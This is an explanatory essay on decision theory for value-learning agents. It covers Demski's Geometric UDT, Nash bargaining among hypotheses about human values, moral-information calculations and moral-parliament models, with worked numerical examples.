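An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance can't postpone the bargain until the evidence is in, but it can make what happens if the bargain fails depend on the evidence. This is the central idea of Demski's *Geometric UDT*, published in November 2025. The hypotheses bargain over a complete policy before any observation, and if they reach no deal, the agent does whatever an updateful agent would have done. The post gives a definite rule for what LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes as letting some probabilities change without fully updating on the evidence.

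### The procedure

The agent first divides its prior into hypotheses H_1, H_2 and so on. For a machine that serves humans, each hypothesis is one answer to what humans value. It then works out π_b, the policy that an updateful agent would follow, which serves as the disagreement point. For every other policy π, it calculates how much better or worse π is than π_b if a given hypothesis is true:

gain_i(π) = E(u given H_i and π) − E(u given H_i and π_b)

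Here E(u given H_i and π) is the expected utility of following π if H_i is true. The agent adopts the policy with the largest product of gains, Π_i gain_i(π). This is the Nash formula with equal exponents, which Demski says he used mostly out of habit. *Geometric UDT* also includes a version that raises each gain to the power P(H_i), the hypothesis's prior probability, so that the result depends less on how finely the agent divides its prior.

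If the agent considers only policies on which no gain is negative, each hypothesis expects at least as much as it would get from the updateful policy. In Demski's terms, puppy-world does at least as well as if humans had built an updateful machine. An updateful agent responds to each observation separately, so it can't concede something in one situation in return for something in another, and its policy may miss improvements that such deals would allow.

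Each hypothesis is guaranteed only what it would get under the updateful policy. In the earlier case, values have zero reach, the prior for rainbows is 0.7, and the reading of humans is right 60 percent of the time. An updateful machine that maximises expected value makes rainbows whatever the reading, so the puppy hypothesis is guaranteed nothing. The rainbow hypothesis already gets its maximum of 100, so any deal that gave the puppy hypothesis more would give the rainbow hypothesis less. Under Geometric UDT, the machine therefore still makes only rainbows.

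Demski also suggests Thompson sampling as the disagreement point. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, with chances equal to the posterior probabilities, and acts as if it were true. By this report's calculation, this gives the rainbow hypothesis an expected total of about 71 and the puppy hypothesis about 29. The product of their gains is largest if the machine always makes rainbows after a rainbow reading and makes them 37 percent of the time after a puppy reading, which raises the totals to about 75 and 34. When the evidence is poor, the choice between two reasonable updateful policies can therefore decide whether a hypothesis gets anything.

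### Puppies and rainbows again

With conclusive evidence, both kinds of updateful machine make rainbows in rainbow-world and puppies in puppy-world. When both hypotheses are fully nosy, this policy yields a total value of 100 if the rainbow hypothesis is true and 90 if the puppy hypothesis is true. Always making rainbows would yield 200 and 0, respectively. Plain UDT prefers always making rainbows at even odds, but Geometric UDT rejects it because the puppy hypothesis would get less than its guaranteed 90.

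So the rule prevents the outcome that Demski calls a catastrophe, but it doesn't pick out learning as the way to prevent it. There are only two universes to fill, and any rainbows beyond one universe's worth replace puppies, so no policy raises both totals above 100 and 90. Swapping matches those totals, as before, and so does ignoring the evidence and tossing a fair coin in each world. All the gains are zero under each of these policies, so the formula can't choose between them.

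Any reach below 1 breaks the tie. If both hypotheses have a reach of 0.95, following the evidence still gives 100 and 90, but swapping gives only 95 and 85.5. Partial swaps fail too, because each hypothesis loses output in the world that counts more for it and gains the same amount in the world that counts less. Following the evidence is then the only policy that meets both guarantees, whatever the prior. At a reach of about 0.01, an updateless machine that began 99 percent confident in rainbows would ignore conclusive evidence for puppies, but under Geometric UDT it would make the puppies.

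### When both values gain from a swap

These results assume that rainbows and puppies are equally easy to make in both worlds. But people may well value what is scarce where they live. Suppose rainbow-world can yield either 100 for the rainbow value or 180 for the puppy value, and puppy-world can yield either 200 for the rainbow value or 90 for the puppy value. Suppose also that both hypotheses are fully nosy and the evidence is conclusive. This example and its arithmetic are this report's own.

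| Policy | Rainbow hypothesis, total if true | Puppy hypothesis, total if true | Gains over the updateful policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence | 100 | 90 | 0 and 0 |
| Swap | 200 | 180 | 100 and 90 |
| Always rainbows | 300 | 0 | 200 and −90 |
| Always puppies | 0 | 270 | −100 and 180 |

Swapping doubles both totals, and their product is 100 × 90 = 9,000, which no mixture of the four policies can beat. An agent using Geometric UDT therefore makes puppies for the humans who love rainbows and rainbows for the humans who love puppies. It would do the same at any reach above one half, since swapping gives totals of 200k and 180k.

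If humans turn out to love puppies, they will live in a universe of rainbows that contains no puppies. The puppy hypothesis still scores 180, because the machine would have made puppies in the other world, and at full reach that counts as much as making them here. The guarantee covers only the hypothesis's total across worlds, including worlds that never came about, so it doesn't cover what the machine does in the world where the hypothesis is true.

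This is a fault only if the hypotheses describe humans incorrectly. Puppy-lovers who have full reach should approve of the swap, for the same reason that an updateless agent pays Omega. But if their reach is really 0.3, the swap is worth 0.3 × 180 = 54 to them, while following the evidence would have been worth 90. A builder who overestimated how nosy people are would therefore have traded away what those people wanted.

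The builder can protect against this mistake simply by including a modest version of each hypothesis, with zero reach, alongside the nosy one, though the post doesn't propose this. If the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two versions, the modest puppy hypothesis is guaranteed its 90 in puppy-world, which the machine can provide only by making puppies there. Likewise, the modest rainbow hypothesis requires it to make rainbows in rainbow-world. The machine therefore has to follow the evidence, however improbable the modest versions are. Under plain UDT, by contrast, even a small probability that values are nosy can stop an agent from learning. Including the modest versions also settles the tie in the original example.

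However, an improbable hypothesis can block a deal that would benefit nearly everyone. If the builder were 99.9 percent sure that human values are fully nosy, the remaining 0.1 percent probability would still prevent the machine from doubling both totals.

### The honest prior and the fair prior

UDT maximises expected utility under the agent's prior, whereas Geometric UDT maximises a product. But the policy Geometric UDT selects is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one hypothesis without being worse for another. By the complete class theorems, such a policy also maximises expected utility under some prior. Demski calls that prior "fair" and the agent's original prior "honest".

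The fair prior comes from the logarithmic form of the Nash formula. A small change in a gain changes its logarithm by that change divided by the gain. Near the chosen policy, a point of utility for H_i therefore counts in proportion to 1/gain_i, or P(H_i)/gain_i in the weighted version. A hypothesis with a smaller gain gets more weight per point.

In the trading example, suppose the honest prior is 0.9 for rainbows. A plain UDT agent would make rainbows everywhere, because that has an expected score of 0.9 × 300 = 270, while swapping has 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 180 = 198. The unweighted bargain still results in a swap. The gains are 100 for rainbows and 90 for puppies, so the fair prior is about 0.47 for rainbows and 0.53 for puppies. A plain UDT agent that started from these probabilities would also swap, because its expected score would be about 189, compared with 142 for always making rainbows.

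The weighted version stays closer to the honest prior. It makes rainbows in puppy-world, and in rainbow-world it has a 35 percent chance of making rainbows and a 65 percent chance of making puppies. The rainbow total rises to 235 and the puppy total falls to 117, which is still above the guaranteed 90. The matching fair prior is about 0.64 for rainbows.

The probability weights prevent a hypothesis from gaining bargaining power by being listed more than once. Without them, if the builder entered the rainbow hypothesis as three identical hypotheses, its gain would appear three times in the product, and the machine would make rainbows in rainbow-world with probability one eighth instead of never.

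A fair prior doesn't always determine which policy the agent should choose. In the original fully nosy example, the fair prior is 9/19 for rainbows, which gives all four policies the same expected score of about 94.7. Under this prior, always making rainbows is as good as following the evidence, so the guarantee has to come from the bargain itself.

Calling the fair prior a probability is also odd, since the agent doesn't believe it. Demski suggests in the comments that under UDT, probabilities feel more like a "caring measure", which expresses how much the agent cares about each possible world. On this reading, the fair prior describes how the agent divides its concern between the hypotheses, not how likely each one is to be true. That makes the switch less strange, but an agent that judged policies by its honest prior would still have a reason to rewrite itself. In the trading example,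 it would expect 270 from becoming a plain UDT agent and only 198 from keeping the unweighted bargain. Geometric UDT is stable only if the agent accepts from the start that fairness between hypotheses limits how far it can pursue expected value.

### Expected value or a guarantee

Commenters on *Geometric UDT* debated at length whether an agent should accept this. The commenter who saw nothing wrong with always making rainbows suspected that the opposite intuition comes from something missing in the example. In this commenter's view, real people don't have Bayesian uncertainty about some ideal "right thing". They want to follow a good process that they trust to tell them whether to value puppies or rainbows, and a correctly built machine would follow it too. The commenter thought updateless reasoning was fine in a hypothetical without that extra structure.

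This seems right about many people. If they want each world to contain what the process supports there, they judge each world by the value that is true in it. Under that standard, following the evidence scored 190 in the earlier calculation, whichever hypothesis was true, and plain UDT learns without a bargain. So the first part of the objection is mainly that fully nosy hypotheses describe humans poorly.

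Demski replied that "50 percent rainbows and 50 percent puppies" could mean two things. If it is the best description of the preferences themselves, Demski agrees that the machine should make rainbows. But it might instead describe people's credences about true values that they don't yet know. In that case, satisfying their true values, whichever those are, is best for them, and Geometric UDT comes close to doing this if value learning works well.

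The commenter's third supposition was that the numbers are credences but both hypotheses care about the two worlds equally. Doesn't that remove the distinction and bring back the first case?

Demski replied by accusing the commenter of insisting on expected utility under an explicit model of one's values, even when another option is provably better by one's true values. Demski compared the argument for Geometric UDT to frequentist statistics, in which a researcher assumes a population has some true frequency and looks for methods with guarantees about it, without assigning it a probability. Demski's argument is that one can know that Geometric UDT is "better according to your true values, whatever they are" without knowing those values.

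The scores from the original example show when that is so.

| Reach of both values | If rainbows are right: always rainbows | If rainbows are right: follow the evidence | If puppies are right: always rainbows | If puppies are right: follow the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

With zero reach, following the evidence is as good as always making rainbows if rainbows are right, and much better if puppies are right. Demski's claim holds in this case, but plain UDT already follows the evidence there. With any positive reach, following the evidence is worse than always making rainbows if rainbows are right, so the agent can't know that following the evidence is better by its true values. It can know only that Geometric UDT is at least as good by those values as the updateful policy, which is a much weaker claim and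 doesn't count against always making rainbows.

Demski partly concedes this. The reply includes an earlier draft, kept for context, in which Demski starts to defend the argument, then breaks off and acknowledges that the commenter may have a point. Demski writes there that the value of tying a superintelligence's values to ours depends on our values not being nosy. The bargain implies the same at full reach, since swapping and tossing coins do as well as learning.

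Without the claim about true values, the guarantee is a form of insurance. At even odds and full reach, it lowers the expected score from 100 to 95 and raises the worst case from 0 to 90. Expected utility gives no reason to accept this tradeoff, because the utilities are already supposed to measure how much each outcome matters. Demski mentions Knightian uncertainty, in which an agent has no definite probabilities for its hypotheses, as another possible justification. But this doesn't give the agent a reason to learn at full reach either. An agent that wanted the best worst case could make rainbows with a probability of 9/19 in both worlds and puppies otherwise, which would give each hypothesis about 94.7 without looking at any evidence.

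The commenter therefore has the stronger argument at full reach, which the example assumes. Partial reach is a better case for Demski. With a reach of 0.01 and 99 percent confidence in rainbows, always making rainbows has an expected score of 99.99 and following the evidence has 99.9. Following the evidence gives up 0.09 points to save puppy-loving humans from a universe without puppies. Rainbows would still win by the commenter's arithmetic, but following the evidence would win if the probability of puppies were 1.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if a universe of puppies were worth 100 instead of 90. Nobody knows a prior or an exchange rate between values that precisely. If the evidence in the original example is conclusive and reach is partial, Geometric UDT makes the same choice whatever the prior and the exchange rate are.

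Another comment proposed a simpler remedy. According to the comment, if a machine maximises the prior average of everything it might learn to value, its designers gave it the wrong preference. They told it to maximise the learned pattern "globally" and should have told it to do so "locally", so that it aims to match its output to the pattern it has observed rather than to be right everywhere. This amounts to building the machine with zero reach. It makes the bargain unnecessary in the puppies and rainbows case, but it ignores any concern that humans really do have for other worlds. In the trading example, the machine would get 100 and 90, although 200 and 180 would be better under both hypotheses.

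### Where the product goes wrong

The formula in *Geometric UDT* ranges over all policies, including those that leave some hypotheses below the disagreement point. A commenter noticed that if two hypotheses both lose heavily under a policy, the product is large and positive, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

This fault affects even the simplest version of puppies and rainbows. With zero reach, following the evidence gives gains of 0 and 0, with a product of 0. Swapping gives each hypothesis nothing, so the gains are −100 and −90, with a product of 9,000. Under the formula taken literally, the machine should therefore make the wrong thing in each world. The usual Nash bargaining condition, which rules out negative gains, fixes this, and Demski clearly assumes that condition when describing the guarantee. The commenter also thought this fault could easily be assumed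 away.

The same commenter also worried that, in the version with probability weights, small gains give improbable hypotheses more weight, because raising a number below 1 to a smaller power makes it larger. A gain of 0.5 becomes about 0.54 at a probability of 0.9 and about 0.93 at a probability of 0.1. But the ranking of policies depends only on how much each factor changes from one policy to another, not on its size. If the agent measured utility in hundredths, the gain would be 50 instead of 0.5, but every policy's product would grow by the same proportion and the ranking would stay the same. In any units, doubling a gain multiplies the product by about 1.87 at a probability of 0.9 and by about 1.07 at a probability of 0.1, so the more probable hypothesis still has more influence. Small gains do get more weight per point, as the fair prior shows, but this is true of Nash bargaining generally,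 whether or not the gains are below 1.

Opposed hypotheses are a more serious problem, which Demski raises in the post. Suppose the trading example includes two further hypotheses, each with a probability of one in a million. Under one, every statue in the universe is good, and under the other, every statue is equally bad. Swapping rainbows and puppies leaves the number of statues unchanged, so the gains are 100, 90, 0 and 0. Their product is zero, the same as for following the evidence, so the rule no longer ranks the swap higher, although the swap doubles two totals and lowers none. Changing the number of statues doesn't help, because whatever one hypothesis gains the other loses. Probability weights don't help either, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Demski confirmed in reply to a commenter that a single conflicting pair spoils the whole bargain.

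One could exclude from the product any hypothesis that can't gain under any permitted policy, while keeping its guarantee. That handles exact opposites, but Demski also mentions approximate ones, which can gain a little. Suppose one policy brings gains of 100 and 90 to the two main hypotheses and 0.01 to each of two near-opposites, and another brings 10, 9, 1 and 1. The unweighted products are 0.9 and 90, so the agent chooses the second policy, giving up nine tenths of the main gains to raise each near-opposite's gain from 0.01 to 1. Probability weights do help here, because if the main hypotheses have a probability of 0.49 each and the near-opposites 0.01 each, the weighted products are about 79 and 9, and the agent chooses the first policy.

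None of this helps if every hypothesis has an exact opposite. Any change that benefits one hypothesis then hurts its opposite, so there are no Pareto improvements over any policy, and the agent can only do what the updateful policy does. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning. It could happen, for example, if a system scores outcomes by a weighted sum of features and the weights can be positive or negative, because reversing every sign turns any scoring function into its opposite.

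Demski suggests fixing this with a "winning coalition", a selected group of hypotheses that includes human values with very high probability. The agent would choose a policy that is Pareto-optimal for this group, and could ignore how the policy scores under other hypotheses. Many opposites could be left out with almost no risk of excluding human values, since nobody seriously believes, for example, that humans value as much illness as possible.

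But a hypothesis outside the coalition also loses its guarantee, so the builders need to know a good deal about human values before the machine has learned anything. Some plausible values are close to opposites on particular questions, as total utilitarianism and anti-natalism are on creating happy people, and a coalition may need both to contain the true value with very high probability. These two at least have something to trade, because they agree on other matters, such as preventing malaria. A coalition works best if its members oppose each other only on some questions and it leaves out only absurd hypotheses.

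### Which worlds belong together

The winning coalition is still only a suggestion. LessWrong's topic page on open-minded updatelessness listed no later posts when it last changed, in May 2026. Demski returned to the idea that year in *Coherent Care*, an essay on what makes a collection of decisions the work of a single agent. It argues that the parts of an agent normally share purposes, as a shark's skin and muscles both help it swim, and that good advice shouldn't set those parts against each other.

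In this setting, Geometric UDT requires the agent to sort possible worlds into groups according to what it might turn out to care about, and to choose a policy that is Pareto-optimal for those groups. An agent that puts all the worlds in one group is an ordinary UDT agent, while one with fine enough groups can behave like an updateful agent. *Coherent Care* allows an agent to refuse Omega on the grounds that it wants its utility in the real world, and the result of the coin toss determines which world that is.

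In the mugging, the agent's choice depends on whether heads and tails are grouped together. If they are in one group, paying gains an average of $4,950 over refusing, so the agent pays. If they are in separate groups and the disagreement point is the updateful policy of refusing, paying leaves the tails group $100 below its guarantee, so the agent refuses. Pareto-optimality alone would permit either choice, since paying is better for the heads group and refusing is better for the tails group.

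A builder could therefore separate worlds by which value is true and group together worlds that differ only in a coin toss. The agent would then pay Omega when only money is at stake, and each value hypothesis would keep its guarantee. *Coherent Care* doesn't explain how to group worlds in general, and Demski describes the picture as not completely worked out. The essay also offers no new treatment of opposed hypotheses.

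## Is it worth finding out which value is true?

In the examples so far, agents got evidence about values without giving anything up. People usually have to spend years studying to get such evidence, or spend money they could have used for something else. How much an agent should give up for it depends heavily on whether each value counts only in the world where it is true.

MacAskill and colleagues use the term "moral information" for anything that ought to change someone's confidence in a fundamental moral claim, such as an argument, an intuition or an experience. They value it the way decision analysts value a weather forecast. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision an agent would make with the information minus that of the decision the agent would make without it, so information that couldn't change the decision has no value.

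In the paper's main example, the leader of a foundation has $10 million to give. Malaria nets would buy 100,000 years of healthy human life. A campaign to get laying hens out of cages would improve a year of life for 380 million hens. She is 99 percent sure that the campaign has no value, and gives 1 percent to a view on which each hen's better year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. On that view the campaign is worth 3.8 million healthy years, so its expected value is 38,000, and she should fund the nets. If she could find out for certain which view is right, she would have a 1 percent chance of gaining 3.7 million healthy years by switching to the hens. That chance is worth 37,000 healthy years, which would cost $3.7 million to buy with nets. So she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to find out, or up to $2.7 million if the fee comes out of the $10 million. MacAskill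 and colleagues remark that foundations almost never spend money on this kind of information.

Their calculation gives both views zero reach. Suppose instead that both have a reach of k. By this report's calculation, in the world where the hens matter, the campaign adds 38,000 to the score and the nets add 1,000 + 99,000k. If k is above about 0.37, the leader would fund nets even after learning that the hens matter, so she should pay nothing to find out.

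### A parliament with no reason to ask

A commenter on Wei Dai's *Value Uncertainty and the Singleton Scenario* (posted 24 January 2010, according to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*) raised a similar problem for bargaining. If a button would randomly raise the vote share of some members of a parliament and lower that of others, no member can expect to gain from pressing it, so the parliament has no reason to devote many resources to pressing it. Moral inquiry looks like such a button to delegates who share the agent's beliefs. Yet the commenter thought that working out one's morality is worth "vast resources".

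The argument relies on a rule called conservation of expected evidence. An agent's confidence in a hypothesis now must equal the average of the confidence it expects to have after seeing the evidence:

P(v) = Σ_e P(e) × P(v given e)

If the average were higher than the agent's present confidence, the agent would already have reason to be more confident. In a forum comment, Lloyd applies the rule to a philanthropist who is 40 percent confident in a theory and suspects that further study would raise this to 50 percent. Lloyd points out that the philanthropist should already be growing more confident because of that suspicion.

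Suppose two theories, A and B, start at even odds, and a test identifies the true one 80 percent of the time. If the test favours A, the agent's confidence in A rises to 0.8, and if it favours B, that confidence falls to 0.2. A delegate for A that shares the agent's beliefs thinks the two results are equally likely, so its expected share of the seats is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. It already has half the seats, so it wouldn't give up anything for the test.

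The delegates might even pay to prevent the test. Suppose the agent divides its budget according to the seats, and each delegate values its share at the square root of its size, so that the first dollars matter most. Half the budget for certain is then worth about 0.71 to each delegate, and an even chance of 80 percent or 20 percent is worth about 0.67. Each delegate would accept as little as 45 percent of the budget for certain to avoid the test, so each would give up to a tenth of its share to keep the agent ignorant.

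Other voting rules produce other results, as the commenter acknowledged. In Wei Dai's example, one value hypothesis has 99 delegates and its rival has one. Under majority vote, the lone delegate gets nothing. A perfect test would give it a 1 percent chance of deciding everything, so it would welcome the test even if it shared the agent's beliefs. The other 99 delegates already win every vote, so they could only lose from the test, and they have the votes to block it.

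Toby Ord replied to the post that neither he nor Bostrom thought bargaining was a very plausible candidate for the one correct method. They would use expected value wherever the theories allow it, and bargaining only where expected value seems ill-defined, such as when weighing happiness for a utilitarian against a broken promise for a Kantian. This reply narrows the objection but doesn't answer it. In the remaining cases, expected value can't determine how much inquiry is worth either, so the delegates would have to decide, and they would give it no value.

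### Delegates who expect to win

The fix, from a reply in the same discussion, is for each delegate to make its predictions as if its own theory were correct, instead of using the agent's predictions. In the example, the delegate for A now thinks the test has an 80 percent chance of favouring A. It therefore expects A's share to be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 after the test, and the delegate for B expects the same for B, so both would give something up to have the test run.

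One reader worried that the conclusion is fixed in advance, since the delegate is sure of its theory before any evidence comes in. The reply was that the delegate would be at fault only if it could declare any result favourable, which it can't. It predicts a 20 percent chance that the test will go against its theory, in which case it loses seats like any other delegate. Another reader objected that nobody can expect new data to shift their own opinion in a particular direction. That is true, but a person can expect it to shift someone else's. For example, a defendant who knows he is innocent can expect a DNA test to change the jury's mind without changing his own.

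The delegates never have to change their minds, because the agent allots their seats by its own probabilities, which it updates on the evidence in the ordinary way. Each delegate must also use the agent's figure for how often the test favours A when A is true, rather than its own. If a delegate could claim that every possible study would vindicate it, the charge of fixing the conclusion would be fair.

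The table below compares the rules when one unit of resources is at stake. Each theory values whatever part of the unit it receives, and the delegates in the last two rows divide the unit in proportion to their seats. The scores in the first two rows are expected totals under the agent's prior, and those in the other rows are what each delegate expects.

| Rule | Score without the test | Score with the test | Worth of the test |
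|---|---|---|---|
| Each value counts only where it is true | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Each value counts fully in both worlds | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Delegates share the agent's beliefs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each delegate assumes its own theory is true | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

With zero reach, the test raises the agent's chance of serving the true value from 0.5 with a blind pick to 0.8. With full reach, the test adds nothing. A blind pick is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0, which averages 1, and following the test is also worth 1, because the true value gets 0.8 in its own world and 0.2 in the other. In between, at reach k, the test adds 0.3 × (1 − k).

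The delegates in the last row would give up less for the test than the agent in the first row because they divide their resources and so make less use of what they learn. Even after the test favours A, they leave a fifth of the unit to B. Whichever theory is true, it will receive 0.68 of the unit on average, so the delegates' confidence doesn't inflate that figure.

Uneven odds can reverse the comparison. Suppose A starts at 0.9 and B at 0.1. A result in favour of B would lower A only to about 0.69, so an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness with zero reach would serve A whatever the result and would gain nothing from the test. An agent that divides its resources would change the division after either result. Its delegate for B expects the test to raise B's share from 0.10 to about 0.25, and its delegate for A expects a rise from 0.90 to about 0.92, so both want the test. In general,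 for a theory with prior p, a delegate who assumes the theory is true expects its share to rise by the variance of the agent's posterior divided by p, which is above zero for any test that could change the posterior.

### Why belief and concern come to the same thing

A theorem about machines with several owners explains why the repair works. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two players with different goals and different beliefs about the world who build a machine to act for them both. Each knows the other's beliefs, but neither wishes to revise their own in response. Critch asks which policies are Pareto-optimal when each player judges a policy by their own beliefs.

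The theorem gives the form that every such policy must take. After the machine has made observations o, it chooses the act a with the largest value of

Σ_i w_i × P_i(o) × E_i(U_i given o and a)

Here w_i is a fixed starting weight for player i, P_i(o) is the probability that player i gave to the observations (taking the machine's earlier acts as given), and E_i(U_i given o and a) is the utility player i expects from the act. The factor P_i(o) moves weight towards whichever player better predicted what the machine has seen, so a player's interests gain or lose influence depending on how accurate its beliefs are.

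In Critch's example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives it all to Alice when it looks red and all to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. With equal starting weights, the formula produces this policy. When the cake looks red, giving Alice all of it scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5, and splitting it scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 10. Critch proves that a robot whose weights never change can't match this policy, because at least one of them would always expect less than 27.

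If the players have the same beliefs, P_i(o) is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. The weights then keep their initial values, so the rule is to maximise a fixed weighted sum of the players' utilities, as in the economist John Harsanyi's theorem on combining people's preferences.

The players can be delegates for value hypotheses, with the agent's prior probabilities as their starting weights. If each delegate assumes that its own hypothesis v is true, it gives evidence e a probability of P(e given v). The machine then weights v by P(v) × P(e given v), as it would if every value had zero reach. If the delegates instead share the agent's beliefs and care about every world, the machine weights v by P(v) alone, whatever the evidence. The parliament that wouldn't pay for a test is therefore a case of Harsanyi's rule. If the agent planned to reallot the seats after each piece of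 evidence, such delegates would also do at least as well, and often better, by agreeing beforehand to ignore the change.

A delegate can get the factor P(e given v) from its beliefs or from its concerns. One that is certain of v scores a policy by

Σ_e P(e given v) × u_v(act on e).

One that shares the agent's beliefs but cares only about the world where v is true scores it by

Σ_e P(v and e) × u_v(act on e) = P(v) × Σ_e P(e given v) × u_v(act on e).

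The second score is the first multiplied by P(v), which is the same for every policy, so the two delegates rank all policies alike. Multiplying a delegate's scores by a constant doesn't change the Nash bargain either, so substituting one delegate for the other makes no difference to the bargain if the disagreement point is the same. Anyone who dislikes delegates with false certainties can therefore describe them as clear-headed delegates with zero reach. In effect, the repair brings in the view that a value counts only where it is true, which gives the parliament a reason to learn.

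Critch's result also suggests that the confident delegates could do better than 0.68. Like Alice and Bob, they disagree about what the test will show, so both would rather bet on it. If the winner takes the whole unit, each expects 0.8. The test is then worth 0.3 to each, the same as under the zero-reach rule.

### What a moral theory predicts

Critch also considers treating the weights as beliefs about a hidden variable that determines both how the world works and which utility function is correct to pursue. Critch calls this reading a bit unnatural, and for Alice and Bob it is a fiction, since the color of a cake has no bearing on who ought to eat it. But Critch suggests that an agent acting efficiently for a mixture of outlooks might experience the shift in weights as finding the answer to a moral question.

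For a machine that serves humans, the variable is real, because the same facts about people determine which value hypothesis is true and produce the behaviour the machine observes. Moral philosophy is a harder case. Utilitarianism doesn't obviously predict which arguments philosophers will discover next. A person can treat study as a test of it only if they think convincing arguments for utilitarianism are more likely to turn up if it is true than if it is false. Someone who doesn't think so gives the same P(e given v) to every theory, and then study is worth nothing under any of these rules. So the repair doesn't, and shouldn't, give a reason to study to someone who doubts that moral inquiry tracks the truth.

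If delegates also disagree about ordinary facts, the theorem implies that a theory whose delegate happened to forecast the weather well would gain power over moral decisions. Lloyd avoids this problem by giving every delegate the empirical beliefs that the agent's evidence supports, apart from what follows from each delegate's certainty about its own theory.

### Lloyd's oracle

Lloyd uses that certainty to develop a bargaining account of moral information, a subject Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't discuss. Suppose an agent thinks T1 and T2 are equally likely to be true and will later have to spend 100 units of some resource. Spending it all on X scores 1,000 on T1, spending it all on Z scores 1,000 on T2, and spending it all on a compromise, Y, scores 900 on both. Before that, the agent can pay an infallible oracle w dollars to reveal which theory is true, and each dollar paid lowers the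 score by one point on either theory.

Without the oracle, an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness buys Y, which has an expected choiceworthiness of 900. With the oracle, the agent buys X or Z, depending on which value is true, and gets 1,000 − w either way, where w is the oracle's price. So the oracle is worth consulting at any price below $100.

In Lloyd's model, the representatives of the two theories would sign a contract to buy Y if there were no oracle, which gives each of them 900. Each representative is certain that the oracle will endorse its own theory, after which the agent will have no credence in the other theory and that representative will control all 100 units. Each therefore expects 1,000 − w from consulting the oracle, so both want to consult it at any price below $100, the same limit that expected choiceworthiness gives.

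Under expected choiceworthiness, the oracle must be very accurate to be worth anything. Suppose that buying the other theory's favourite scores −1,000, in line with Lloyd's earlier three-option example. By this report's calculation, an oracle that is right with probability q is then worth 2,000q − 1,900. Each percentage point of error lowers that value by $20, and at 95 percent accuracy the oracle is worth nothing, because the agent would buy the compromise whatever its answer. A reach of just over 0.05 for both theories would make even an infallible oracle worthless.

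The match between the two prices also depends on the symmetry of Lloyd's example. In the foundation's case, the stakes and the credences are both lopsided. Under Lloyd's model, the representative of the view that caged hens don't matter would own $9.9 million of the $10 million, and the other view's representative would own $100,000. The first is certain that an inquiry would vindicate it and give it the whole budget, less the fee. It can gain at most $100,000, so it would refuse any higher fee. The second would pay far more, but it owns only $100,000. It could promise to pay the rest out of its winnings, but the first would put no value on that promise, because it is certain the second will win nothing.

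So under the property-rights model the foundation would pay at most $100,000 for perfect moral information, compared with $2.7 million under expected choiceworthiness. The model protects the agent from fanaticism by limiting what an improbable theory's representatives can spend, but this also limits what the agent will pay to find out whether the theory is true. That seems a drawback, since a small chance of having made an enormous mistake is a good reason to investigate. However, the $2.7 million depends on how much a hen's better year is worth relative to a healthy human year, which nobody knows. If it were worth a four-hundredth as much instead of a hundredth, the figure would fall to about $0.8 million, while the representatives' limit would stay at $100,000.

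## Should later evidence undo what the values would have agreed earlier?

Delegates who bargain before the evidence arrives can make a deal that looks bad afterwards. Wei Dai described such a case in 2014, though the evidence in his case is about the size of the universe, not which value is right.

### Tom and Eve

People used to think the universe might support an unlimited amount of computation. The best guess today is that it can support only about 10^120 operations before life becomes impossible. Wei Dai imagines two people making a deal when both possibilities seemed equally likely. Tom is a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible and cares about the far future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mainly about her own next few years. They agree that if the universe turns out to be small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If it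 turns out to support at least 3^^^3 operations, a number far too long to write out, Eve will give Tom $100,000.

Tom expects to lose $450,000, but he accepts the deal because he thinks money could do far more good in a vast universe. The deal is worth making if a dollar there does more than ten times as much good as a dollar in a small universe.

Someone torn between utilitarianism and egoism has both a Tom and an Eve in their moral parliament. Suppose, to use this report's own figures, that each side directs half of a budget. A dollar is worth 1 to the egoists in either universe, while to the utilitarians it is worth 1 in the small universe and 1,000 in the vast one. Without a deal, each dollar of the budget is worth an expected 250.25 to the utilitarians and 0.5 to the egoists. If the utilitarians instead direct none of the budget in the small universe and 90 percent of it in the vast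 one, those figures rise to 450 and 0.55, so both sides vote for the change.

Suppose the universe then turns out to be small. The utilitarians have traded away their votes for that case, so the egoists make every decision, even though the person finds utilitarianism exactly as plausible as before. Wei Dai still seemed to care about "astronomical waste", the value lost when the universe's resources go unused, even when supposing the universe was certainly small. The delegates never made this deal, but an updateless agent pays Omega without having promised to, and the same reasoning suggests acting as if the delegates had made it. Wei Dai asked whether this was a reason to stop caring about astronomical waste, and whether delegates should make such deals from now on, since cosmology is still uncertain.

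One commenter answered that a parliament shouldn't redistribute power unconditionally, because its decisions need to stay sensitive to what it discovers later. Another pointed out that in this case both sides want to give up some of that sensitivity. The egoists want the utilitarians to have less power in the near term, and the utilitarians will accept less if they get more in a vast universe.

Another suggestion was that the puzzle only shows that the parliament is a bad model. Wei Dai had become more sceptical of parliaments but thought the problem was not confined to them. If theories can't trade, the agent will sometimes choose an option that is worse than some alternative according to at least one theory and better according to none. In the example, refusing the deal yields 250.25 and 0.5 when 450 and 0.55 are available.

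Expected choiceworthiness may also leave utilitarianism with almost no influence in the small universe, even without a deal. With the scores as given, utilitarianism keeps its influence there, because a dollar is worth 1 on both theories. But if the agent sets the exchange rate by giving each theory the same best possible score across both universes, it divides the utilitarian scores by 1,000, which removes almost all of that influence.

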